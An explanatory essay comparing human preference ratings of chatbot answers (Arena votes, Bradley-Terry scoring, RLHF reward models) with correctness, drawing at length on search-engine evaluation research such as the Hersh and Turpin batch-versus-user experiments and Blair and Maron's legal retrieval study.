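# Human preference ratings of chatbot answers and correctness, in the light of search engine evaluation

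## What do relevance scores, satisfaction, preference ratings and correctness each measure?

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two chatbot answers is better, or a score they give to a single answer. AI companies use these ratings to compare and train chatbots. A rating records what the person liked, which is separate from whether the answer was correct. The rater may not know if it was correct, and how closely preference and correctness agree has to be measured.

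Search engine researchers had scored systems in the laboratory for decades, assuming that a better score meant more help for the person searching. *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) tested this assumption on real searchers, who did not do measurably better with the higher-scoring engine. A second experiment had the same result, according to Sanderson's survey *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (2010). Both experiments compared laboratory scores with what people managed to get done. People often retell the finding as showing that better scores did not make users more satisfied, which Hersh and Turpin did not test.

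### Batch evaluation and average precision

Batch evaluation means scoring a search system on fixed queries and stored relevance judgments, with no user present. It needs a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The researcher loads the documents into the system, submits the queries, and uses a formula to score each list of results against the judgments. Other groups can reuse the collection for years and compare their systems with published results.

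The method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at Cranfield in England, who wanted independent tests of rival library indexing schemes. Sanderson recounts that an earlier test by others ran into trouble because two groups separately judged which documents were relevant to 98 requests and often disagreed. Cleverdon therefore centralised the judging. For his second collection, in the early 1960s, he took about 200 recent research papers and had each paper's author write down the question it addressed and rate the works it cited for relevance to that question, on a scale of 1 to 5. His students then checked every document against every question and took anything they found back to the authors. The collection had 1,400 documents (titles, authors and abstracts) and 221 questions. TREC, an evaluation exercise that the US standards institute NIST started in 1992, applied the same design to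 much larger collections of news and government text.

TREC's assessors mark a document as relevant if any part of it would belong in a report on the topic. This does not depend on the document being accurate, so a newspaper article with the wrong figure for Cuban sugar exports is still relevant to a query about them. Scholer and Turpin (2009), in *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, put the average overlap between different assessors' judgments at only about 45%. They also cite an analysis in which around half of the relevant documents were marginal, containing little beyond the topic statement itself.

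The two basic scores are precision and recall. Suppose that the collection holds *R* documents relevant to a query, and that the system returns *n* documents, *x* of them relevant. Precision is *x*/*n*, the share of what came back that is relevant. Recall is *x*/*R*, the share of what is relevant that came back. Neither depends on the order of the list, and order matters a great deal to someone reading from the top. Average precision takes it into account:

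$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(k)\cdot rel(k)$$

Here *N* is the length of the list, *P(k)* is the precision of the first *k* results, and *rel(k)* is 1 if the document at rank *k* is relevant and 0 otherwise. Average precision is the sum of the precision values at each rank where a relevant document appears, divided by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. A relevant document that the system never returns adds zero to the sum. The mean of average precision over all the queries in a collection is called MAP, for years one of the field's main measures.

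For example, if a collection has three documents relevant to a query, System A might rank them 1, 2 and 3, while System B ranks them 2, 4 and 6.

| Rank | System A | Precision noted | System B | Precision noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | relevant | 1/1 | not relevant | |
| 2 | relevant | 2/2 | relevant | 1/2 |
| 3 | relevant | 3/3 | not relevant | |
| 4 | not relevant | | relevant | 2/4 |
| 5 | not relevant | | not relevant | |
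| 6 | not relevant | | relevant | 3/6 |
| **Average precision** | | **1.0** | | **0.5** |

A's score is double B's, yet a person who reads six titles finds all three documents with either system and loses perhaps a few seconds with B. The difference matters to someone who gives up after three titles, because they get three documents from A and only one from B. A system can even score higher while being less useful to some people. Suppose a system C puts two of the documents at ranks 1 and 2 and misses the third. Its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, which is higher than B's, though a person who needs all three documents can get them from B but not from C.

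So the importance to people of a difference in average precision depends on how far they read and what they need. Sanderson makes a similar point about choosing between scores. Precision over the first ten results is a sensible score for a casual web searcher, who wants a few good results on the first page, whereas a patent searcher wants every relevant document.

### Task performance and satisfaction

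Task performance is how well or how quickly a person completes a task with a system, scored against an outside standard. Hersh and colleagues gave searchers up to 20 minutes per topic to find as many instances of something as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. NIST's assessors had listed the known instances, and each searcher's score was the share of them that the searcher's saved documents covered. Scholer and Turpin used a simpler task and timed how long people took to find one useful document.

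Satisfaction is a person's own report of how content they are with a result or a session, usually given as a number on a questionnaire, with no outside standard involved. In the study by Hersh and colleagues, searchers rated their satisfaction with the results for each topic from 1 to 5. They also filled in a longer form about the interface, but only once, at the end, because the two engines had identical interfaces, so its score could not be used to compare the engines. The study mainly compared the instances that searchers found with each engine.

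Satisfaction and performance are easy to confuse because the term "user-based evaluation" is used for both. Falk Scholer's slides *The Psychophysics of Search* (2012) list time, success and satisfaction together as outputs of "user-based evaluation", and *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides by Voorhees, sums it up as "how satisfied is user?" A reader who finds the Hersh and Turpin result under that label could therefore think it measured satisfaction. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) makes a similar mistake with a related 2006 experiment by Turpin and Scholer. It cites the experiment as a sign that precision and satisfaction correlate weakly, but the experiment measured how fast people found a relevant document and how many they found in a set time. Scholer and Turpin's own literature review separates satisfaction from performance and places Hersh and Turpin under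 performance.

The distinction matters because people can be satisfied and wrong. The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which studied an IBM search system used in the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The system held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 information requests, and paralegals ran the searches, revising them as many times as the lawyers wanted. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant the lawyer believed it had found at least that share.

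Blair and Maron then drew samples from parts of the database that the searches had not retrieved, and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests scored, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

The results looked good to the lawyers because 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, and they could not see the four-fifths of relevant documents that the search had missed. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers might be mistaking high precision for high recall, and checked whether the requests that satisfied them at the first attempt had higher precision than the rest. Precision was a little higher for those requests (85.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so that explanation remains a plausible guess. The study covered only one system and two lawyers. Its recall figures are estimated upper limits, so the true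 values were, if anything, lower.

### How preference ratings are collected and turned into scores

The best-known source of preference ratings for chatbots is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes by picking one answer, calling a tie, or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. The drawback is that nobody knows what a vote was for. It may reflect accuracy, tone, length, layout, or a mixture that even the voter could not separate.

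The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. Constantin wrote in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (June 2026) that every major lab used the site and that its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

A preference leaderboard is a ranking computed from many such votes. Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each chatbot *m* gets one number, ξ (the Greek letter xi), and the probability that *m* beats another chatbot *m′* in a vote is

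$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further *m* is ahead, the closer the probability is to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A computer searches for the scores that would have made the votes people cast most probable. Two chatbots can be compared even if they were never paired, through their records against common opponents. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the model is also easy to extend, for instance to adjust for the style of answers.

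Arena publishes its scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For the week ending 6 September 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of the rankings, showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1507 points and its Claude Opus 4.6 in second with 1505. On this scale, the leader should win 50.3% of votes between the two, and the margins of error (5 points and 4 points) are larger than the gap. Even against the model in 22nd place, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with 1480, the leader's expected share is only about 54%, so models can be far apart in rank when the votes between them are nearly even.

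The formula does not take correctness into account. A chatbot that wins 60% of its votes against a rival ends up about 70 points ahead, whether voters preferred its answers for being right or for being pleasant. A ranking can still follow accuracy, because it pools thousands of votes. The answer-level question of whether a voter picks the correct answer within one pair is therefore separate from the model-level question of whether average ratings put the more accurate model first.

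An invented example shows how votes can rank two models correctly overall even though single votes are very weak evidence of which answer is right. Suppose model X is right on 80% of questions and model Y on 60%, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is right, voters choose the correct answer 55% of the time. Otherwise they choose at random. X then wins 51% of all votes, and about ten thousand votes are enough to put it ahead. But this result is fragile. If Y's style wins it 52% instead of 50% of the votes when both models are right or both are wrong, X's share drops to 49.9% and the order flips.

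Votes also combine a relative judgment about which answer is better with an absolute one about whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, but rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Chen and colleagues describe voters as having a threshold of acceptable quality and pressing "both are bad" when neither answer reaches it. That threshold apparently rose as people got used to better chatbots. A person's choice between two answers therefore looks like a steadier measurement than their verdict on whether an answer is good enough, though voters could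 still consistently prefer the wrong answer.

Developers also use preference ratings to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect prompts with two or more answers each and have people mark the one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. This training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward model's outputs in place of ξ. Finally, the chatbot produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The chatbot thus learns to produce whatever the raters tended to favour, including accuracy to the extent that they noticed it.

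### Correctness, and questions that have no correct answer

An answer is correct if its claims are true and settle the question. Showing that an answer is correct requires evidence independent of the rater's impression, and the kind of evidence depends on the kind of answer.

The checker compares a short factual answer, such as the year of a treaty, with a reference answer. Multiple-choice benchmarks work this way. Someone still has to decide how to score "I don't know", which is not false but does not answer the question, and some reference answers are wrong.

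A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses most of the information. A checker can instead look up each claim separately. The share of claims that are true is a kind of precision. The equivalent of recall is the share of what the person needed to know that the answer included. This is harder to measure because it requires a list of what the answer should have contained, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same problem. Claims also differ in importance. If an answer about a medicine makes ten claims and only the dose is wrong, nobody should follow it, even though 90% of its claims are true.

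A checker can run a program on test cases and compare its output with the correct output. HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Chiang and colleagues list among benchmarks with a known ground truth, uses this method. Passing the tests shows that the program works on the tested inputs. It can still fail on others, or meet the tests' requirements when the user wanted something else.

Some requests have no correct answer, such as a name for a cat, a limerick, or a warmer version of an email. For these, preference may be the right thing to measure, though it matters whose preference it is, since a wedding speech has to please the guests more than the person who requested it. Chiang and colleagues built their site partly because a definitive ground truth is hard to establish for many complex tasks and sometimes unattainable. However, a question can have a correct answer that is hard to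 establish. Whether two drugs interact dangerously has an answer even if the person voting cannot check it, and preference does not become the right measure just because checking is difficult.

A leaderboard's votes come both from requests that have a correct answer and from requests that don't, and separating them afterwards can be impossible. The log that Chen and colleagues used records about 1.8 million votes, with the language of each prompt and flags for code and mathematics, but not the text of the prompts or answers, so nobody can use it to check whether the winning answers were right. Many requests are also a mix of the two kinds, such as a letter of condolence, which has no single correct wording but must get the dead person's name right.

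## What happened when people used the search engine that scored better?

To test whether a better batch score helps people, Hersh and colleagues needed two search engines that differed clearly in average precision but in nothing else a searcher would notice. They first looked for such a pair, then gave both engines to searchers, and finally repeated the batch evaluation on the topics the searchers had worked on.

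### Choosing the engines

Both engines were versions of MG, a search program that lets a researcher change the formula for ranking documents without changing anything else. The baseline used a standard formula called TF*IDF, which scores a document by the query words it contains. A word adds more to the score if it appears often in the document (term frequency, or TF) and if few other documents contain it (inverse document frequency, or IDF). In a newspaper archive full of articles on commodity prices, the word "Cuban" would probably count for more than the word "sugar".

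Hersh and colleagues compared this baseline with newer formulas on 14 topics from the two previous years of TREC's interactive track, in which research groups tested their systems with human searchers. The documents were *Financial Times* articles from 1991 to 1994. Each topic asked for instances of something, and NIST's assessors had already recorded which articles contained them, so the researchers counted an article as relevant if it contained at least one instance. They used each topic's short description as the query.

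TF*IDF had a mean average precision of 0.2129. Two versions of pivoted normalisation, which adjusts how a document's length affects its score, scored 33% and 34% higher. The largest gains came from Okapi, a formula in which each repetition of a word adds less credit than the one before. Three versions of it scored 65%, 70% and 81% higher than TF*IDF. Hersh and colleagues used the best version, which scored 0.3850, in the experiment with people.

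### The experiment with searchers

The participants were twelve librarians from the Pacific Northwest and twelve graduate students in medical informatics at the researchers' university in Oregon. All had plenty of experience with online searching. Each session lasted three and a half hours and began with questionnaires, a practice search, and tests of spatial, logical and verbal ability. Each person then searched three topics with one engine, took a break, and searched three more with the other. They had 20 minutes for each topic. The researchers varied the order so that differences in topic difficulty or tiredness wouldn't favor either engine.

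The shared web page listed up to 50 article titles at a time and showed the text of any article the searcher opened. Searchers wrote their own queries and could try as many as they liked. They noted each instance on a worksheet and saved an article that mentioned it.

Searchers were scored on instance recall, the share of known instances that their saved articles covered. NIST's assessors had compiled the list of instances from the results of all the groups in the track. For example, they listed 12 countries that imported Cuban sugar, so a searcher whose articles covered three of them scored 0.25. Saving more articles about the same three countries would not have raised the score.

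Searchers averaged 0.33 with the baseline and 0.39 with Okapi, a gain of 18.2%. Instance precision also rose, from 0.74 to 0.80. Librarians and students both averaged 0.36.

Hersh and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, here the engine, the topic, the individual searcher and the type of searcher. The p-value for the engine was 0.226, meaning that if the engines were equally good for searchers, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 23% of such experiments. This is above the usual 5% limit, so the difference was not statistically significant.

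The effect of the engine also varied between topics (p = 0.027), and all of the difference between the engines came from the Cuban sugar topic. Since this one topic raised the average across six topics by 0.06, its own scores must have differed by about 0.36, or roughly four more countries out of the 12. Hersh and colleagues could not say why this topic stood out. It had far fewer relevant articles than average, which they thought might have amplified random differences in how people searched.

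They also warned that a simple t-test on the overall averages could have led to the opposite conclusion, that engines that do better in batch evaluation also do better with users. That test would treat the 144 searches as independent, but each person did six of them and each topic was searched 24 times.

### Repeating the batch evaluation on the new topics

Okapi's 81% lead was measured on older topics. Hersh and colleagues repeated the batch evaluation on the six new topics to check that the lead held there, because without it the searchers would have had nothing to benefit from.

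| Topic | Known instances | Relevant articles | TF*IDF average precision | Okapi average precision | Change | Searchers' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408i | 24 | 71 | 0.5873 | 0.6272 | +6.8% | no difference |
| 414i (Cuban sugar) | 12 | 16 | 0.2053 | 0.2848 | +38.7% | better with Okapi |
| 428i (falling birth rates) | 26 | 40 | 0.0546 | 0.2285 | +318.5% | no difference |
| 431i | 40 | 161 | 0.4689 | 0.5688 | +21.3% | no difference |
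| 438i | 56 | 206 | 0.2862 | 0.2124 | −25.8% | no difference |
| 446i | 16 | 58 | 0.0495 | 0.0215 | −56.6% | no difference |
| **Mean** | 29 | 92 | 0.2753 | 0.3239 | +17.6% | +18.2%, not significant |

Okapi was still ahead on the new topics, but by only 17.6%. Hersh and colleagues suggested that these topics were easier for the baseline because they had about three times as many relevant articles as the old ones. The lead probably also shrank because the researchers had picked the best-scoring of several formulas on just 14 topics. Part of the top formula's lead in such a comparison is usually luck, which does not carry over to new topics.

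On the topics that users actually searched, the better-scoring engine improved average precision by 17.6%, not by the 81% often cited when people say that the improvement made no difference to users. Users' instance recall rose by 18.2% on average. Hersh and colleagues noticed how close the two figures were. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two measures need not rise in proportion. Still, the averages alone give no sign that the batch evaluation overstated the benefit.

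The results for individual topics look less reassuring. On the topic about falling birth rates, Okapi's average precision was more than four times the baseline's, but searchers did no better with it. That topic should have shown the largest benefit if batch scores predicted task performance topic by topic. Okapi scored worse than the baseline on two other topics, yet searchers did no worse with it. The Cuban sugar topic was the only one where both the batch score and searchers' performance improved. These results are the experiment's best evidence of a gap between batch scores and task performance, but only about a dozen people searched each topic with each engine, so a modest effect on any one topic could easily have been missed.

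### How much can six topics show?

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The published difference of 0.06, with a p-value of 0.226, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to +0.17. The data are therefore compatible with Okapi making searchers anywhere from about 15% worse to 50% better, a range that includes both no effect and a gain of 17.6%.

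If Okapi did raise instance recall by 17.6%, and the benefit varied between topics about as much as it seems to have done here, an experiment with six topics would produce a significant result only about one time in five. It would need around 30 topics to have a four-in-five chance. Hersh and colleagues treated their topics as a sample of all the topics people might search for, which is the right approach if the conclusion is to apply beyond those six. The main uncertainty then comes from which six topics the track used, so recruiting more searchers would not have helped much.

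The batch result on the new topics has the same weakness. The birth-rate topic alone accounted for 60% of Okapi's net gain, and without it the lead falls to about 7%. A paired t-test on the six pairs of scores gives a p-value of about 0.24, almost the same as the searchers' 0.226. In *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues later described the difference in batch scores as significant and the difference for users as not significant. But Hersh and colleagues reported no significance test for the batch scores, and the t-test here does not support that description. Six topics are too few to show that Okapi helped people, and by the same standard they are too few to show that it ranked documents better on those topics. The evidence that it was the better engine comes mostly from the earlier 14.

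Non-significant differences were common in the interactive track. According to the abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), a Sheffield group tested 24 people on the same six topics, with and without relevance feedback, which revises a query using documents the searcher has marked as relevant. Searches with relevance feedback were marginally but not significantly better. A Rutgers group compared two ways of suggesting search terms and found no significant difference in performance or in which system people preferred. It is unclear from these results whether the features made little difference or the shared design could seldom detect a difference.

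In their first report, for the TREC meeting of November 1999, Hersh and colleagues wrote that the average improvement was comparable to the batch result but not significant, and that resolving the question would take more queries. The 2000 paper repeats the call for more queries and more varied tasks, and describes the outcome as limited by its six queries and single type of search. But its abstract leaves out the comparable average gain, and its discussion opens by saying that batch and user experiments "do not give the same results". The data support only the weaker claim that the experiment failed to confirm that the results agree.

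Hersh later made the statistical objection himself, about TREC's user studies in general. *More Statistical Power Needed*, by Hersh, Moy and colleagues, describes a 2002 experiment with 16 students, the minimum the track allowed. The strongest correlation they found was 0.41, between what people knew before searching and how well they answered afterwards, and it was not significant (p = 0.12). They calculated that reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take 47 people. They compared TREC's small studies with medical trials criticized for being too small to detect a useful treatment, and attributed the problem partly to TREC's yearly schedule and the participating groups' limited resources. They also cited work by Buckley and Voorhees showing that even batch evaluations need at least 25 to 50 queries to give stable results.

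### The question-answering experiment

*Further Analysis of Whether Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) describes a second comparison, which the group ran for the following year's TREC. Searchers now had to answer factual questions from newspaper and newswire articles. They could stop once they had found the answer, whereas in the earlier task they had to keep collecting instances until the time ran out.

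Al-Maskari and colleagues report that the better engine had a MAP of 0.35, about 30% higher than the baseline's 0.27, but that people did not answer significantly more questions with it. They say there were 24 searchers and six questions. Six is probably a slip, because that was the number of topics in the first experiment. Hersh and Over, who organised the task, set eight questions (*The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report*, 2001). Eight is still very few, and Al-Maskari and colleagues suggest that the small number of topics may explain why neither experiment found a link between batch scores and user performance.

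However, in the question-answering task, people with the baseline engine entered three times as many queries to answer the same proportion of questions correctly as people with the higher-scoring engine, according to Smith and Kantor's summary of the two earlier experiments in *User Adaptation*. In the instance-finding task, the difference in the number of queries was not significant.

The better engine seems to have saved people work on the questions, even though it did not make them more accurate. A person who gets a poor list can reword the query and try again, and a score that counts only correct answers does not measure this extra effort. Someone with less time or patience than a paid volunteer might have given up after the first query, and could have found the answer only with the better engine. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that people who were willing to make an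 effort could make up for a weaker engine, at least on these tasks, but not the broader conclusion that better ranking does not help users.

### Why a better ranking might not lead to better results

The batch evaluation used the topic descriptions as queries, whereas the searchers wrote their own. One possible explanation is that Okapi was better only on the topic descriptions. If so, the searchers would have seen equally good lists from both engines.

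Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, checked whether searchers had seen better rankings by scoring the results of the queries they had typed. The better engine had ranked relevant documents higher for these queries too, by a margin comparable to the batch gain. Turpin and Hersh concluded that the searchers had most likely been able to find and use relevant documents further down the list.

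This is plausible given how average precision works. If a query has a single relevant document, moving it from rank 20 to rank 5 raises average precision from 0.05 to 0.20. That fourfold improvement, similar in proportion to the one on the birth-rate topic, saves the searcher from reading 15 titles. With 50 titles on one page and 20 minutes available, reading 15 titles takes very little time. It would take longer on a page that showed ten results at a time, so the size of the gap may depend partly on the layout. Turpin and Hersh returned to the interface's role in a two-page note, *User interface effects in past batch versus user experiments* (2002).

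Searchers can also fail to recognise a good document, in which case ranking it higher doesn't help them. The Sheffield group studied this at the TREC meeting where the question-answering task was set, according to its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2000). Its engine placed more than half of the relevant documents it retrieved in the top ten and 80% in the top 30. The searchers did not necessarily look at these documents, and they rejected over half of the relevant ones they did examine.

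Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. TREC's assessors counted even marginal documents as relevant, so a searcher under time pressure might sensibly pass over an article that mentioned the answer only in its last paragraph. But the figures show that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The searcher still has to open the document, spot the relevant passage and accept it, and a batch evaluation covers none of these steps.

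### What did go with success

Hersh and colleagues found no significant effect of the engine, so they looked for other possible predictors of instance recall. They had more than 30 measurements to try, including age, experience, the ability tests, a log of what each person did, and the questionnaires filled in after each topic.

The number of documents a person saved was strongly associated with success (p < .001), which is nearly true by definition because the score was calculated from the saved documents. Hersh and colleagues nevertheless suggested that counting saved documents might replace the laborious work of having assessors list every instance. The Rutgers group also found that the number of documents saved followed instance recall, and concluded that outside assessors might be unnecessary for this task. Using the count this way depends on people saving documents with some care, because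 it would give the highest score to someone who saved everything. People mostly did take care in the 2000 experiment, where instance precision was between 0.74 and 0.80.

Document recall, the share of relevant articles retrieved, was also associated with success (p < .001). Searches that retrieved more of the relevant articles tended to end with more instances found. Document recall is an ordinary relevance measure of the kind used in batch evaluation, so the experiment gives no reason to think that such measures are unrelated to what people achieve. It did not show that switching engines changed the outcome.

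People who opened more articles to read in full also found more instances (p = .002). Hersh and colleagues thought this supported an unpublished observation that reading speed matters in this task. It also fits the idea that searchers can compensate for a weaker ranking, since a fast reader can work through a worse list in the same 20 minutes.

Two of the three questionnaire answers associated with instance recall were about ease and confidence. People did better on topics where they said the search had been easy (p = .003) and where they were confident they had found every instance (p = .01). The evidence on confidence is weaker than its p-value suggests. The study tested more than 30 variables one at a time, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = .01 by luck alone is better than one in four. Confidence can also rise and fall with success and still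 be too high throughout. On average these searchers found little more than a third of the known instances, so anyone who was sure they had found them all was probably wrong.

Hersh and colleagues do not list searchers' satisfaction with their results among the variables associated with instance recall. The 2002 experiment found almost no correlation (−0.09) between satisfaction with the interface and the quality of people's answers, but with 16 people it could have missed a fairly strong relationship. These experiments therefore offer no support for using satisfaction in place of a check on what people found, though they don't show that satisfaction and success are unrelated.

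The remaining association was unexpected, because the more familiar people said they were with a topic, the fewer of its instances they found (p < .001). Hersh and colleagues suggested that this could be a by-product of the laboratory setting, or that knowledge of a topic may have lulled people into "a false sense of security", so that they searched it less thoroughly.

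## Did later search studies confirm the gap?

Later studies only partly confirmed the gap. Several groups repeated the comparison with more topics or closer control over what searchers saw. Some again found that people did no better with higher-scoring results, while others found clear benefits. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far apart the scores were, whether the score suited the task, how well searchers coped with a poor list, and whether they agreed with the assessors about relevance. Researchers also asked people which list they preferred and how satisfied they were. In some conditions those answers followed batch scores, but they didn't show that anyone had got more done.

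### Small differences and few topics

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, controlled the quality of the results directly by correcting a real search system's mistakes one at a time, in random order, until its output reached a chosen level of accuracy. Their measure, bpref, is based on the share of the irrelevant text that ranks below each relevant piece of text, so a perfect list scores 100%. The uncorrected system averaged 62%, and the lists in the experiment ranged from 50% to 98%.

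The 33 people hired for the study had to find every part of the answer to a question and mark a passage that supported each part, with no time limit. One question asked which US states and territories hold caucuses instead of primaries, and its answer had 19 parts. With the most accurate lists of search results, people took an average of 40 minutes per question and found 56% of the answer parts, compared with 58 minutes and 38% with the least accurate lists.

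Better results helped users, but not evenly. The share of the answer they found per minute rose steeply between 50% and 60% accuracy, hardly changed from 60% to 90%, and rose steeply again above 90%. An engineer could greatly improve accuracy between 60% and 90% without any measurable benefit to users.

The overall trend is better supported than the exact shape of the curve. The lowest levels used only questions that were hard for the system, and the highest levels used only easy ones. The lowest level also had only 32 trials, compared with 143 at the 80% level. Allan and colleagues saw the same trends in the hard and easy questions separately, but advised caution about their significance tests.

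Al-Maskari and colleagues deliberately chose search engines that differed widely in performance. They ran three engines on each of 56 topics and kept the ones with the highest and lowest average precision for that topic. The mean scores across topics were 0.20 and 0.05. Fifty-six students then searched eight topics each, four with the better engine and four with the worse one, and had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could. They saved 3.37 relevant documents per topic with the better engine and 2.21 with the worse one. They also saved their first relevant document sooner with the better engine, after 1.47 minutes instead of 1.83.

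Al-Maskari and colleagues sorted the topics by the difference in average precision between the engines and split them into four groups of 14 to see how much the size of that difference mattered. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 4, and an asterisk marks a significant difference between the engines.

| Gap between engines | Average precision, worse and better engine | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction |
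|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and 5.00* | 2.21 and 2.35 |
| Second | 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and 4.08* | 2.20 and 2.70* |
| Third | 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and 2.49* | 1.72 and 2.31* |
| Smallest | 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | 2.04 and 2.29 |

The benefit shrank as the engines became more alike and was no longer significant in the last group, partly because each group had only 14 topics. When Al-Maskari and colleagues pooled the two groups with the smaller gaps, people saved 2.24 documents with the better engine and 1.79 with the worse one, a significant difference (p = 0.02) even though average precision differed by only 0.03.

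They also sorted the topics by relative difference. Where the better engine led by only about 30%, people saved 2.50 documents with it and 2.32 with the other, a difference that was not significant. The better engine in the earlier question-answering experiment had about the same relative lead, so the lack of a significant benefit there is consistent with this result.

Small sets of queries also make batch scores unreliable. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) tested five pairs of ranking formulas from the development of a commercial search engine, using about 12,000 queries with relevance judgments. Most of the pairs differed by less than one point out of 100. In samples of 50 to 200 queries, the usual size of a TREC test, the formula that its developers expected to be better scored higher in only 50% to 90% of samples. One formula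 gave much better results for some rare queries and slightly worse results for many common ones. On MAP, it usually lost in small samples and won in large ones.

### Scores that do not fit the task

Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, gave people lists of search results with a mean average precision (MAP) between 0.55 and 0.95. According to Al-Maskari and colleagues, 30 people searched 50 topics. One task was to find a single relevant document as fast as possible, and the other was to find as many as they could in five minutes. MAP had no significant relationship with the time taken to find one document, and only a weak relationship with the number found in five minutes.

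This evidence against MAP seems weaker than the wide range of scores and the many topics suggest, because even the worst lists were good by the standards of the earlier experiments, in which the better engines scored 0.32 and 0.35. In a reply to Tunkelang (2008), *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation*, a reader also objected that going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes only very small changes in the ranking.

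MAP is also poorly suited to the first task because average precision rewards finding every relevant document, and the searcher needed only one. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant documents. A list that starts with an irrelevant document and then gives all 100 relevant ones has an average precision of about 0.96. A list that starts with 55 relevant documents and misses the other 45 scores 0.55. Someone who needs one document is better off with the second list, since its first result is relevant.

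Turpin and Scholer did find a weak but significant link between speed and a much simpler score, whether the first result was relevant. In 2009, Scholer and Turpin tested the effect of the first result alone. They built lists of ten results whose pattern of relevance differed only at the first position, where the result was irrelevant, relevant or highly relevant according to TREC assessors. They asked people to imagine that their boss urgently needed information on a topic. Each person typed a query, which they could not reword, then got one of the prepared lists and had to save one useful document.

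The median time was 89.6 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 80.9 when it was relevant and 70.5 when it was highly relevant. Times were significantly shorter with a highly relevant first result than with either of the other two grades. The difference between relevant and irrelevant first results was not quite significant (p = 0.099), probably because so many documents in the middle grade were marginal. Scholer and Turpin recommended counting that grade as irrelevant in batch scores.

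The 37 people in the analysis were computing students, and the researchers had matched their task to the score. Within those limits, a batch score did predict how people performed. The saving of about 19 seconds is fairly large given that the second result in every list was at least partly relevant, so a bad first result should have delayed people only briefly.

Al-Maskari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared several scores. The share of relevant documents in the first ten results had the strongest correlation with the time to save one document (−0.43, compared with −0.29 for average precision). The share in the first 200 results best predicted the number of relevant documents saved (0.62, compared with 0.42 for average precision). This supports Sanderson's point that a casual web search and a patent search need different scores.

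### Searchers who make up for a poor list

Smith and Kantor tested how people respond to a deliberately degraded search engine. They recruited 36 people to search 12 topics with what they were told was Google, and offered $40 to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone saw normal Google results for the first four topics. For the next four, one group still saw normal results, a second saw results from rank 300 onwards as if they were the top results, and a third saw results from varying ranks, mostly 300th or lower.

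Smith and Kantor compared how each group changed between the two sets of topics. Neither group with poor results differed significantly from the control group in the number of good sources found or the time taken. The group that always got results from rank 300 typed more queries per minute. Both groups with poor results were more likely than the control group to pick out a good source when one appeared.

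Smith and Kantor concluded that people had adapted and done just as well, but their figures are also consistent with a sizable loss. The group shown results starting at rank 300 found 0.6 fewer good sources per topic, relative to the control group. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 fewer to 0.2 more, and the average across the whole experiment was only 1.7 good sources per search. The share of the group's choices judged bad also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group, according to a researcher who rated them later without knowing which engine they came from.

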